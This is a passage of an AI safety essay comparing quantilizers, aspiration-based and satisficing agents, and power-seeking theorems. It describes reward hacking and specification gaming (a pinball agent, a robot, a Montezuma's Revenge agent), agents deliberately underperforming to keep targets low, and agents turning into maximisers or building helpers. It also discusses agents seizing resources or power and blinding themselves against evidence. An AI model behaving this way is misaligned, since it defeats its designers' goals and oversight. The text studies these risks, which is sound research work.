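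If an action a has probability p(a) in the base distribution, the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most p(a)/q. With q = 0.1, an action with a base probability of 0.001 rises to at most 0.01. The same limit applies to harm. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can be zero but not negative. Then

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q)c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a),

where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful for this to hold. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

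MIRI gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Suppose that 90% of a human trader's plans would gain about 5 each and 9.9% would gain 20. The remaining 0.1% would gain 100 by crashing the market, at a cost of 1,000 to everyone else. The agent's utility function counts only the gains:

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a crash | Expected gain | Expected harm to others |
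|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the trader | 0.1% | 6.6 | 1 |
| Quantilizes with q = 0.1 | 1% | 20.8 | 10 |
| Quantilizes with q = 0.01 | 10% | 28 | 100 |
| Maximises | 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

With q = 0.1, the agent gains about three times as much as the trader, and the expected harm is still smaller than the gain. Lowering q to 0.01 adds little gain and makes the expected harm far larger. The definition doesn't specify q, so to choose it the designer needs some idea of how bad the worst plans in the base distribution are and how often they occur.

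The rule also partly answers the worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser to do its job, since a quantilizer will rarely build one if people rarely do. But MIRI says quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One difficulty is that if the agent quantilizes afresh at each step, the limits on how much more likely each action can become multiply. With q = 0.1, a sequence of three unusual actions can become 1,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, and a sequence of six a million times as likely. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete plans, but then the designer needs a trustworthy distribution of complete plans, which is much harder to get than one of single actions.

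Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers an agent whose score is only a rough guide to what the designer wants. He writes true performance as the score plus a hidden part. The agent is shown how to behave by human demonstrations, and he assumes that the hidden part lowers the demonstrators' performance by at most k on average. *When to use quantilization* explains the intuition that a teacher may forget to include some failures in the score, but shouldn't leave out mistakes that they themselves often make. If the hidden part can only lower performance, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee.

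Quantilizing may fail badly if the hidden part can also raise performance. Suppose half the demonstrations are careful, with a score of 1 and a hidden benefit of 10, and half are reckless, with a score of 2 and a hidden cost of 10. The hidden parts cancel on average, so copying everyone gives an average true performance of 1.5. A 0.5-quantilizer keeps only the reckless half, so its true performance is 2 − 10 = −8. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden costs are both unlimited, only imitation has any guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, maximising the score also has a guarantee, and the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising.

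He then tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. An agent that maximised the score gamed it in every task. A car in a valley was supposed to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, so it stayed on the right-hand hill. A one-legged robot was supposed to hop but earned points for leaning forward, so it fell over. In a pinball game, the agent got a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human demonstrations did better than the maximisers at the intended goal in all three tasks.

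The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. A quantilizer that used the top 1% of demonstrations was much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization beats the baselines, which is true of the maximisers but not generally of imitation. His experiments give good evidence that staying close to human behaviour prevents some gaming, but only weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitation.

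Best-of-N sampling, which is already common with language models, is closely related to quantilization. A model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N, so its probability is at most N times what it was for a single sample. Best-of-10 can therefore make an answer at most ten times as likely, which is the same limit as for a 0.1-quantilizer.

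*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) looks for ways to stop best-of-N from rewarding answers that exploit a flawed score. It shows that if the true quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of N is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a typical answer, even with a perfect score to choose by. The actual improvement is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten samples, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 therefore adds less than a third to the improvement, but it raises the limit on expected harm tenfold. When the score is unreliable, a designer loses fairly little by keeping N small.

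### Aiming at a stated average

A quantilizer still ranks actions by how much they achieve. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that doesn't treat more as better. It has one or more metrics, such as money spent or fruit bought, and an aspiration set, which contains the expected totals that count as acceptable. To buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of oranges and apples, for no more than €1 each, the agent would use the set

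{(o, a, c): o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, c ≤ o + a = 10},

where o and a are the numbers of oranges and apples and c is the cost in euros. An eleventh apple would be a failure. The agent never combines the metrics into a single score, so it has no exchange rate at which extra fruit could make up for overspending.

The agent first calculates the set of expected totals it could achieve from each state with each action, working backwards from the final states. Dima and colleagues call this the feasibility set. With a single metric, it is the range from the lowest expected total to the highest.

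Suppose the agent aspires to a total of exactly 6 and has two actions, worth 4 and 8. Neither action achieves this by itself, but if the agent takes each with probability 1/2, the expected total is 6. For an aspiration of 5, it would take the action worth 4 with probability 3/4.

In a longer task, the agent has to update its aspiration as events unfold. Imagine an action that leads with equal probability to a poor state, from which the agent can achieve 0 to 4, or a rich one, from which it can achieve 4 to 16. Before acting, its feasible range is the average of the two, 2 to 10, and an aspiration of 6 lies halfway along it. When the agent sees which state it is in, it aims halfway along that state's range, which means 2 in the poor state and 10 in the rich one. These average 6, as required. For an aspiration e, the general rule with one metric is

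new aspiration = V_min + (V_max − V_min) × (e − Q_min)/(Q_max − Q_min),

where Q_min and Q_max are the ends of the action's range and V_min and V_max are the ends of the new state's range. The agent then chooses its next action to fit the new aspiration, and repeats the process until the task ends. Since each new aspiration is feasible and the averages always work out, the agent is certain to fulfil its original aspiration in expectation.

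With several metrics, the feasibility sets become shapes with many corners, and calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation. Dima and colleagues replace each set with a simpler shape inside it, such as a triangle for two metrics. The corners of the triangle are the expected totals of three simple policies, and d metrics need d + 1 policies. Finding suitable policies seems to take a number of attempts proportional to d, though the evidence for this is numerical rather than a proof. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

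An agent can usually fulfil an aspiration in many ways, and it can use that freedom to act more safely. At each step it may pick a preferred action by any method the designer likes. It then finds a second action that offsets the first, and chooses randomly between them, giving the preferred action the highest probability that still keeps the expected total at the aspiration. If the aspiration is 6, the preferred action is worth at most 5 and the balancing action at least 10, the agent can take the preferred one 80% of the time.

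Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for picking the preferred action. The agent could favour actions that make the final total less variable, such as aiming for 4 and 8 instead of 2 and 10 in the example with the poor and rich states. It could also stay close to a default policy learned from people, much as a quantilizer does. Another criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world's future if it tried or if something inside it failed. When nothing is random and every course of action leads through different states, disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of courses open to the agent. A state that leaves 8 courses scores 3 bits, and one that leaves 1,024 scores 10. A cautious agent would prefer the first state because it would have less power to cause disorder there.

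Information gain has also been suggested as a criterion for cases where the agent's model of the world is imperfect. A designer could then use a deficiency-driven motive inside a sufficiency-driven goal. The agent would explore, but only among actions that still fulfil its aspiration.

A safety score can be as flawed as any other score, and an agent that maximised it might do something just as extreme. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend making safer actions more likely without always choosing the one with the best safety score. They add that choosing randomly among adequate actions is a safety measure, because a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

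The method can also express limits on risk. If the metrics record whether certain events happen, the aspiration can be, for example, at least a 90% chance that a delivery succeeds and at most a 1% chance of an accident. Satisficing is another special case, where the aspiration is any expected total from some minimum up to the highest possible. An agent with that aspiration can be free to maximise at first but not later, because the algorithm shrinks aspiration sets as it passes them on, and the upper end may fall below the most that the agent could achieve.

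The guarantee holds only if the agent has a correct model with the probability of every transition, and the world is finite and acyclic, meaning the agent can never return to an earlier state. In a task of fixed length, a designer can meet the second condition by including the time in the description of the state, though this adds many more states. Dima and colleagues report that early experiments with a single metric suggest a learning agent could estimate the quantities it needs without a known model, but they leave a proper test to future work. A slightly corrected version of their paper from February 2025 has the same limits.

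Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the average. An agent that aspires to 6 fulfils its goal if it gets 0 half the time and 12 the other half. That may be acceptable for a shop's daily takings but not for a patient's dose of medicine.

### What the designer has to know

The designs differ even on a simple choice. Suppose an agent can take one of four actions, which produce 2, 4, 8 and 100 units of something, and 6 units would be enough. People choose these actions 50%, 30%, 19% and 1% of the time.

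| Design | What the agent does | What the designer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 6 | Takes 8 or 100, with no preference | A level that is high enough and within reach |
| Set point of 6 | Takes 4 or 8, with no preference | The right level, and how to measure the quantity reliably |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.2 | Takes 8 with probability 95% and 100 with probability 5% | What people do, how often, and roughly how harmful it is |
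| Aspiration of 6 | Takes 4 or 8, each half the time | The right level, and what every action leads to |

The quantilizer is the only one that doesn't need a figure for how much is enough. It produces 12.6 units on average, more than twice what anyone needs, because q limits how unusual its actions are, not how much they achieve. A quantilizer has no level at which its goal is met, although MIRI describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing. Its designer assumes that people's usual actions are tolerably safe, which is reasonable for driving a car but hard to check for a task no one has done.

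A set point and an aspiration look alike in the table, but they differ when an action's results vary. If a fifth action produced 0 or 12 units with equal probability, an agent with an aspiration of 6 could take it every time, because it averages 6. An agent with a set point of 6 would be 6 units off either way, so it would do better with the action that produces 4 or the one that produces 8. A set point is therefore safer when each result matters, provided the designer can measure it.

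The two designs also respond differently to mistakes about the world. If the action that should produce 4 units really produces 40, a planning agent that relies on its model keeps choosing that action as often as the one that produces 8, and averages 24. A homeostatic learner gets a large penalty the first time it takes the 40-unit action and soon avoids it. But it has to overshoot before it can learn, so the designer still needs a good model in advance if a single large overshoot would be disastrous.

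## Whether an agent with an adequate-performance goal stops when it has enough

A designer who asks for "enough" usually expects the agent to do the job and then stop, but this can go wrong. The agent may never be sure that it has enough, or it may reach the required level by building something that doesn't stop. Someone may keep raising that level, or rival agents whose goals have no upper limit may drive the agent out of use.

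### An agent that is never quite sure

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem of certainty in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI with the goal of making a million paperclips has reason to keep working after it has made them, because it can't be certain that it has succeeded. It has reason to recount the paperclips, then inspect each one, then build more computers to work out what it might have overlooked. Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns more and more of the world into equipment for a goal that was harmless in itself. *Superintelligence 12* (2014), a reading-group guide to the book, applies the argument to a goal of only ten paperclips.

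The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent does whatever makes it most probable that it meets its goal.
2. It never gives that a probability of exactly 1.
3. Some further action would always raise the probability.
4. Further action costs the agent nothing it cares about.

Narrowing the target doesn't give the agent a reason to stop. An agent that has to make exactly a million paperclips, or between 999,000 and 1,001,000, has no reason to make extra ones, but it has the same reason to recount, because it still gets credit for being more certain that it hit the target.

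Suppose there is a 1% chance that the first count was wrong, and each recount has a 90% chance of finding any shortfall, which the agent then fixes. After ten recounts, the chance that a shortfall remains is one in a trillion. An eleventh recount is worth almost nothing, but a maximiser with nothing else to do will do it anyway. Now suppose that each recount carries a penalty of one millionth of the goal's value. The fourth recount gains nine millionths of that value and the fifth would gain less than one millionth, so the agent stops after four. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, it would stop after seven. So the objection depends heavily on the fourth premise, and even a tiny penalty for effort defeats it in a case like this.

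The third premise is also less certain than it seems. After six recounts, the agent's doubt that it has enough paperclips is one in a hundred million. If it then seized a power station to run a bigger computer, there might be a one-in-a-million chance that people would shut it down and melt the paperclips for scrap. That risk is larger than the doubt the computer could remove, so seizing the power station would make success less likely. But the risk protects people only while they are able to resist.

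In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also worry that a superintelligence that wanted only to paint one car red could spend extra energy making sure the car was red, then build defences so that nobody could ever repaint it. A deadline removes most of this incentive. If the goal is for the car to be red at noon today, nothing the agent does after noon can change whether it succeeded. Before noon, it still has reason to use whatever resources would help. An agent that is never certain of anything is also uncertain of the time, so without a penalty for effort it would have a very small reason to keep guarding the car even after noon.

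Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that an effort penalty that restrains a weak agent may hardly restrain a strong one, because a more capable agent can do more with the same effort. They say that people who claim to have no great ambitions can often imagine wiping out malaria if a friendly genie made it easy.

A designer can instead drop the first premise and let the agent accept any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. In the example, the first count already gives 99%, so the agent never recounts. The threshold should apply to the probability of success, not to expected utility. The satisficer in Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold. If utility is the number of paperclips and the threshold is 9, the agent accepts a 90% chance of making ten. But a commenter under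 the post points out that it would also accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. That plan has an expected utility of ten, even though the agent would almost certainly make no paperclips.

Requiring the agent's confidence to *stay* above the threshold is also risky. According to the discussion under Armstrong's post, such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, because it would then receive no evidence that could lower its confidence.

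### What a threshold permits

A 95% rule tells the agent when to stop looking for a plan, but says little about which plan to pick. Bostrom observed that the first one to occur to the agent might be the plan that makes success as probable as possible, with all the infrastructure that goes with it. Armstrong's objection is more general:

1. A satisficer accepts any course of action whose expected utility reaches its threshold.
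2. A maximiser of the same utility would achieve at least as much on average as the satisficer.
3. So if the satisficer could reach its threshold by carrying on as it is, it could also reach it by turning itself into a maximiser.
4. For an agent that can rewrite itself, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers manage to ban every variant of this technique. The second premise is nearly true by definition, since a maximiser can choose anything a satisficer can. He allows an exception where others penalise an agent for being a maximiser.

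The premises show that a satisficer *may* become a maximiser, which is weaker than the title's claim that it wants to. A commenter's example supports the stronger claim. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips, and if she wins, she can take 9 or refuse them and get 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and get 10, for an expected total of 9. Sally can therefore reach her threshold only by rewriting herself as a maximiser.

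The example works because Sally makes each choice separately. If she could commit to a whole strategy at the start, she would plan to refuse the first prize and would not need to rewrite herself. She would then act like a maximiser in this game, but in games where several strategies were good enough, she could still choose among them in her usual way.

The example also depends on what she values. If nine paperclips were as good to her as ten, she would score 8.5 whether or not she rewrote herself. Armstrong replies, correctly, that such an agent is already a maximiser whose utility has an upper limit. This leaves the designer with two flawed options. Bostrom's objection applies to an agent that maximises a capped score, because it can always become a little surer of getting the full score. An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold avoids that objection, but it may accept a plan that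 creates a maximiser.

How often a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser depends on how it searches. If the task is to press a button, pressing it is simpler than any rewriting. If the task is hard and the agent works by comparing plans until one passes, it might become a maximiser by deleting its stopping rule. So it seems too strong to say that satisficers in general are as dangerous as maximisers, but the threshold itself does nothing to prevent an agent from becoming one.

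The agent can also leave itself unchanged and build another agent to do the work. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a very lazy person who finds an easy way to create a harder-working mind and hands over all the work. In technical terms, they write, "Satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium." A penalty for effort can make this worse. Suppose a job would take the agent 100 hours, building a helper would take 5, and the agent loses a point for each hour of its own work. It then loses fewer points by building the helper, which may keep working after the job is done. If the penalty also covers the helper's hours, the agent loses 105 points with a helper that works as fast as it does, and a helper that never stops eventually loses it more points than any job is worth. The designer therefore has to count all the work that the agent causes, including work by people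 it pays or persuades.

Giving the goal an upper limit addresses the problem more directly. Suppose an agent can achieve anything from 0 to 10 units and its goal is an average between 4 and 6. A maximiser would achieve 10, so the agent has a reason not to become one. Armstrong explains in *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) that maximising is always acceptable under a threshold goal, because more is never worse, but is usually unacceptable when the goal is a range.

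He also admits that an agent with this design could toss a coin, carry out an extreme plan worth 10 if it lands heads, and do nothing if it lands tails. This meets the required average of 5, but the agent carries out the extreme plan half the time. The aspiration-based agents of Dima and colleagues have the same freedom, so they need separate safety criteria for choosing among acceptable actions.

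The range must also lie below what a maximiser would achieve. Armstrong's *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) gives the example of an agent that sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks one as its score. Picking blindly averages 1/2, and always picking the higher averages 2/3. The agent can pick blindly if the range is a narrow band around 1/2, but has to maximise if it is a narrow band around 2/3. The post also notes that, in a world without uncertainty, the agent could turn itself into a maximiser of being in range. If uncertainty then returned, it would have Bostrom's problem again.

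A target range can give an agent a reason to avoid learning. Armstrong, discussing his proposal with a commenter, imagines an agent that wants its belief in some claim to stay between 0.4 and 0.6. If a video would show whether the claim is true, the agent does better not to watch it. If its belief is 0.3, it might have someone unreliable watch the video and describe it vaguely, which could move its belief into the range. An agent with a target average can manage its own expectations in much the same way, so a designer who wants it to keep learning about its work would have to reward learning separately.

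Another reply to the permission objection is to limit side effects. Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* suggest capping the energy, computing cycles or floor space the agent may use. One proposes telling the agent to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise disturbing the world. If the AI can't understand "without disturbing the world", he argues, there is no reason to think it can understand "make ten paperclips". But building an agent that acts on these words is harder than building one that understands them. Making paperclips uses steel and electricity and so disturbs the world a little. The designer needs a measure of disturbance that permits this but forbids building a maximiser, which may need very little steel or electricity at first.

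Quantilizers do not need such a measure if the people they imitate rarely build maximisers. That assumption is fair for workers at a paperclip factory but poor for those at an AI laboratory, so the reply is weakest for an agent that helps with AI research.

Even if one of these replies succeeds completely, it removes only the dangers of maximising. Jobst Heitzig, who worked with Dima on aspirations, argues in *My lab's small AI safety agenda* that designing agents that don't optimise is probably necessary for safety but not sufficient. A powerful agent with the wrong aims can still do a lot of harm, even if it isn't trying to optimise anything.

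### Who sets the level

An adequate-performance goal works only if its designer chooses the right level. If a hospital needs a scan-reading program with an error rate of 1% and the designer sets the target at 5%, the program will stop improving while it is still useless to the hospital. The level can also be far too high. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI that can be satisfied isn't necessarily *easily* satisfied. If it needs the resources of a whole solar system, it would still start on Earth, and people could die as a side effect long before it has enough.

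They also argue that a single insatiable want makes the whole agent insatiable. Suppose an agent earns 1,000 points for completing a delivery, loses 1,000 if it injures anyone, and gets 0.001 points for each paperclip it makes. Once the delivery is complete, paperclips are its only reason to act. If injuring someone would let it make more than a million extra paperclips, it would gain by doing so. The designer therefore has to limit all of the agent's wants, including any it picked up in training without the designer's knowledge.

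A target set at a sensible level may not stay there. The classifier that halved its target after each pass never stopped practising, and a gentler rule has the same effect more slowly. A target that rises by 10% after each success is about 11 times as high after 25 successes, 117 times after 50 and nearly 14,000 times after 100.

An agent that counts only its present task has no reason to do anything now about a higher level next month, but one that wants to pass as many levels as it can has reason to gather data and computing power long before it needs them. It may also have reason to hold back, because if only good results raise the level, barely passing each time keeps its later tasks easy. Economists call this the ratchet effect, as when managers avoided beating a quota because next year's would then be higher.

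A designer can prevent both problems by fixing the level for each task and giving the agent no stake in later tasks. People may still set a higher level each time, but the endless goal is then theirs rather than the agent's. A larger system can also set such levels for its subsystems. Dima and colleagues note that aspirations can arise when a system with an overall objective to maximise divides its work into subtasks. For example, a profit-maximising system might order exactly 10,000 screws from a subsystem that has no goal of making more. The subsystem would stop at 10,000, but the larger system would then place another order.

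### Whether maximisers would win

According to the competitive objection, agents that always want more achieve more, and developers and customers will notice this and choose them even if other agents are safer. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that companies won't build lazy AIs because laziness isn't profitable. Users want their requests met in full, and companies want AIs that think better and keep users engaged. Someone could train an AI with penalties for doing more than a problem needs, but Yudkowsky and Soares guess that no company would, because the penalties would spoil tenacious agents such as OpenAI's o1. If a large international project did so, they expect it would produce a "surface patch" that would not survive once the system became superintelligent. They think a mind can plan more simply and stably by pushing the world in one direction than by pushing a little and making sure that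 nothing else pushes harder. They present this as a lesson from research so far, not an experimental result.

Richard Ngo makes a more cautious version of the argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. He writes that it is unclear which kinds of training will produce the most capable systems, but that if several work, economic pressure should favour the ones that produce the most agentic AIs, because those will be the most useful. A system that wants to help its users understand the world may be worth more than one that only answers their questions.

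One reply is that a limited goal is different from laziness. Yudkowsky and Soares plausibly argue in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* that hard objectives require tenacity, but an agent with a demanding, fixed target can be as persistent as any maximiser until it reaches that target. Andrew Wiles, for example, worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, and one correct proof was enough. Ngo's account of agency supports this distinction because it treats the scale of an agent's goals as separate from its ability to plan and adapt. Customers could in principle buy an agent that plans and adapts well without having large-scale goals. However, Ngo expects developers to want large-scale goals too, for jobs such as running a company, where decisions play out over years.

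Another reply, from a commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, is that nobody would pay the electricity bill for an AI that never stopped optimising and simulating. This is a good point about a maximiser that ignores its costs, but a commenter on *In Praise of Maximizing* (2015) points out that a maximiser can count the cost of its search. Such an agent would stop thinking about each decision at a sensible time and move on to the next opportunity for profit.

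However, it is hard for an agent to judge how much thought a decision is worth. David Thorstad's *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes a regress in which deciding how long to think about a decision is a further decision that also takes thought. A real maximiser must end this regress with a rule of thumb, so it is not guaranteed to beat a satisficer with a better rule. Russo and Van Roy's satisficing learner, for example, was well ahead of the maximiser in the early periods.

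The same uncertainty appears in a discussion on *faul sname's shortform*, where neither side offers a measurement. One participant claims that a group of agents with unlimited goals, if they could cooperate, would have considerable advantages over a group of homeostatic ones. Another asks whether that remains true if each agent has limited ability to predict and predicts certain things better than the others do.

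Whether buyers will keep an agent that stops when it has enough depends largely on what they are competing for. A shop that needs its accounts done correctly by Friday gains nothing if the agent keeps working on them over the weekend. An investment fund, however, wants to do better than other funds, and no fixed return guarantees that. Suppose two funds start with equal money, and one uses an agent that settles for 8% a year while the other's agent makes 10%. After 30 years the first fund has grown tenfold and the second more than seventeenfold, so the second holds 63% of their combined wealth. The first fund may replace its agent long before then, even if the agent meets its goal every year.

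The competitive objection is strong for finance, war and the race to build better AI, but weak for work that people order to a specification. It also gives developers a reason to dislike other measures that might reduce an AI's effort. For example, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* acknowledges that satisfying an AI's wants might make it "try less hard".

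### Which versions of "enough" survive

| Version of "enough" | Endless checking | Becoming or building a maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Make it as probable as possible that the level is reached | Fails | Fails; the agent is already a maximiser |
| The same, with a deadline and a small penalty for effort | Survives if checking soon stops being worth the penalty | Fails unless the penalty also covers helpers and side effects |
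| Accept any plan with a 95% chance of reaching the level | Survives | Fails |
| Keep the average within a range | Survives | Survives for a pure maximiser, fails for a mixture of extreme and useless plans |
| Keep the average within a range, and prefer actions with few side effects | Survives | Survives if the measure of side effects is sound |
| Quantilize over human behaviour | Survives, though no level counts as enough | Survives where people rarely build maximisers |

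None of these designs prevents people from setting a bad performance level, raising it after every success or buying a maximiser instead. A designer can make an agent indifferent to what level is set later, but those choices belong to its owners and to whoever regulates them.

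## How rewards without an upper limit lead to accumulation of capability

An agent that a hedge fund buys because it never has enough has an open-ended reward: some further reward is always obtainable, so no state completes its goal. A long-standing worry about such agents is that they would spend most of their effort on becoming more capable, whatever their makers built them to do. The argument has four premises:

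1. The agent can always get more reward.
2. Greater capability, such as computing power, money, skill or knowledge, lets it collect reward faster later on.
3. It expects to run for a long time and gives weight to that time.
4. Acquiring capability costs it less reward than the capability brings back.

If all four premises hold, the agent does best by building up capability first and collecting reward afterwards. The argument can also apply to a curious agent. Such an agent meets the first premise if its world keeps giving it new things to learn, but not if its total information gain is finite and nearly used up. It meets the second because better instruments let it learn faster.

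### A factory that can produce or grow

Suppose an agent runs a factory for 100 steps. In each step it either produces at its current rate, which starts at 1 unit per step, or spends the step raising that rate by 10%. If it raises the rate k times and then produces, it makes

(100 − k) × 1.1^k

units. This is largest when k is 89 or 90, which both give about 53,000 units. An agent that never invests makes 100.

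Raising the rate means giving up one step's output but adds a tenth of that amount to every later step, so it is worthwhile when more than ten steps will follow. The agent therefore produces only in the last ten or eleven steps, however long the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, it raises the rate for the first 989 or 990. Someone who watched the factory for the first 900 steps would see it grow but never make anything. They could not tell what it was meant to make, since the plan is the same for paperclips and vaccines. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions a parallel in economics, turnpike theory, which studies how certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal.

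Other instructions lead to quite different behaviour:

| Instruction | Steps spent raising the rate |
|---|---|
| Make as much as possible in 10 steps | 0 |
| Make as much as possible in 100 steps | 89 or 90 |
| Make as much as possible in 1,000 steps | 989 or 990 |
| Make at least 50 units within 100 steps | None needed |
| Make at least 50 units as fast as possible | 15 to 18 (it finishes in 27 steps) |
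| Make at least 5,000 units within 100 steps | At least 48 |

An agent with a modest target and a generous deadline doesn't need to grow, but it still can. If it has to make 50 units, it could invest for 99 steps and make over 12,000 in the last one. A limit on the goal also does little to reduce growth if the agent is in a hurry or the target is large. An agent that wants its 50 units as soon as possible spends more than half its time on growth, and one with a target of 53,000 would follow almost the same plan as a maximiser.

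### What weakens the incentive

Discounting works more like a switch than a dial. If the factory runs forever and the discount factor is γ, raising the rate pays only if

0.1 × γ/(1 − γ) > 1,

which means γ has to exceed about 0.909. At γ = 0.9 the agent never invests, however long the run. At γ = 0.95, with 100 steps, it invests for 85 of them. Where the switch sits depends on how fast capability can grow. If each investment raised the rate by 12% instead of 10%, the agent with γ = 0.9 would go from never investing to investing for 75 steps out of 100. A designer who relies on discounting therefore has to know in advance how good the opportunities for growth will be, and these may improve as the agent does.

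If the factory runs forever and γ is above the threshold, there is no best plan, because any plan that starts producing is worse than one that starts a step later. An agent that always took the better plan would never produce anything. Real systems plan over a limited time, so the length of that time determines when they switch from growing to producing.

The effect of diminishing returns depends on what diminishes. If each investment adds a fixed 0.1 units per step instead of 10%, the agent invests for 45 steps out of 100 and makes about 300 units. If the rate grows by 10% as before but can't exceed 10 units per step, the agent invests for 25 steps whether the run lasts 100 steps or 1,000. Its reward still has no upper limit, since a longer run always brings more. But once the rate reaches 10, extra capability doesn't increase the reward, so the second premise fails.

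An agent whose reward is the logarithm of its output still invests for 89 or 90 steps, because the plan with the most output also has the most reward. A reward that flattens out in this way changes the agent's plan mainly when growth is risky. Suppose each investment has a 1% chance of destroying the factory, and the agent does all its investing before it produces anything. An agent that maximises expected output invests for 88 steps, which leaves the factory a 41% chance of surviving. If the reward for x units is instead x/(x + 50), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, the best plan is to invest for 15 steps, and the factory has an 86% chance of surviving.

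That last reward has an upper limit but can always increase a little more, like the classifier's reward for reducing its error. The possible gain keeps shrinking, so if adding capability always subtracts a fixed amount from the reward, the gain eventually becomes smaller than that amount and the fourth premise fails.

### Rewarding capability directly

The factory grows only because growth leads to output. A designer can accidentally create a stronger incentive by rewarding the means as well as the end. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple case in which an agent must pass through an unpleasant stage to collect a large prize, then wait a long time before it can try again. Suppose the stage gives −1 point per step, the prize gives 100, and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Repeating this cycle earns about 1 point per step. If the designer, knowing that the stage leads to the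 prize, scores the stage at +5 instead, the agent can earn 5 points per step by staying there. It therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Van Roy reports a proof that even a slight reward for the means has this effect if the prize is large enough and the wait long enough.

Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge. People compared clips of the game, and a program inferred a reward from their choices. Players have to climb a ladder to reach a key, so people presumably preferred clips in which the character climbed. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there.

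If the designer rewarded the factory for its production *rate*, it would invest for all 100 steps and make nothing. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo raises the related possibility that an agent always rewarded in training for gathering resources could come to want as many as possible for their own sake. No amount of output would then be a reason to stop gathering them.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

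The factory has one kind of capability and one way to get it. Several researchers have tried to prove the more general instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of goals give an agent reason to gather resources or power. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom had argued for it informally.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each step the agent assigns its resources to regions and acts in each of them, and some actions yield new resources. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region, and it picks a plan with the highest total. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether the agent would leave alone a region it doesn't care about, such as the one where people live.

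They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it uses and yields some extra, as a solar panel repays the energy that went into making it. Their three theorems assume that the agent can spare whatever the cheap lunch needs to get started:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best plans takes resources from it.
- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, *every* best plan takes them.
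- The same is true if the agent cares about the region, provided it cares less than the resources would gain it elsewhere.

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already found the idea obvious. The second theorem applies only if the region's resources let the agent do better, and an upper limit on the goal can prevent this. If the agent can already achieve everything it wants without those resources, only the first theorem applies. The agent may then still take the resources, but it gains nothing by doing so.

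The Bit Universe, a toy example, shows how an unlimited goal differs from a limited one. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which permanently ruins the bit, or use a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. Suppose it is indifferent to a region of 100 bits and there are 300 zeros elsewhere. It will burn all 100 bits, or all but one, to flip zeros in the other regions. If it cares about the region only a little, it still burns the bits there. If it cares more, it turns many of them into ones and burns the rest, which is no better for anyone who liked them as they were. But if it wanted only 50 more ones, it could burn 50 of the zeros elsewhere, flip another 50, and leave the region untouched.

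Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to argue that neither the abundance of resources in space nor the benefits of trade would reliably protect people from a powerful AI. Even with access to space, the AI would have reason to strip the Earth unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They find that implausible because each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day. The AI would trade with people only while trade brought in more than taking their resources. They acknowledge that their agent is a perfect maximiser with a fixed utility function, and the model does not show what an agent with limited foresight would manage to do.

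Turner and colleagues ask how many goals favour power. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to get reward from there, where the average E runs over many possible reward functions R:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

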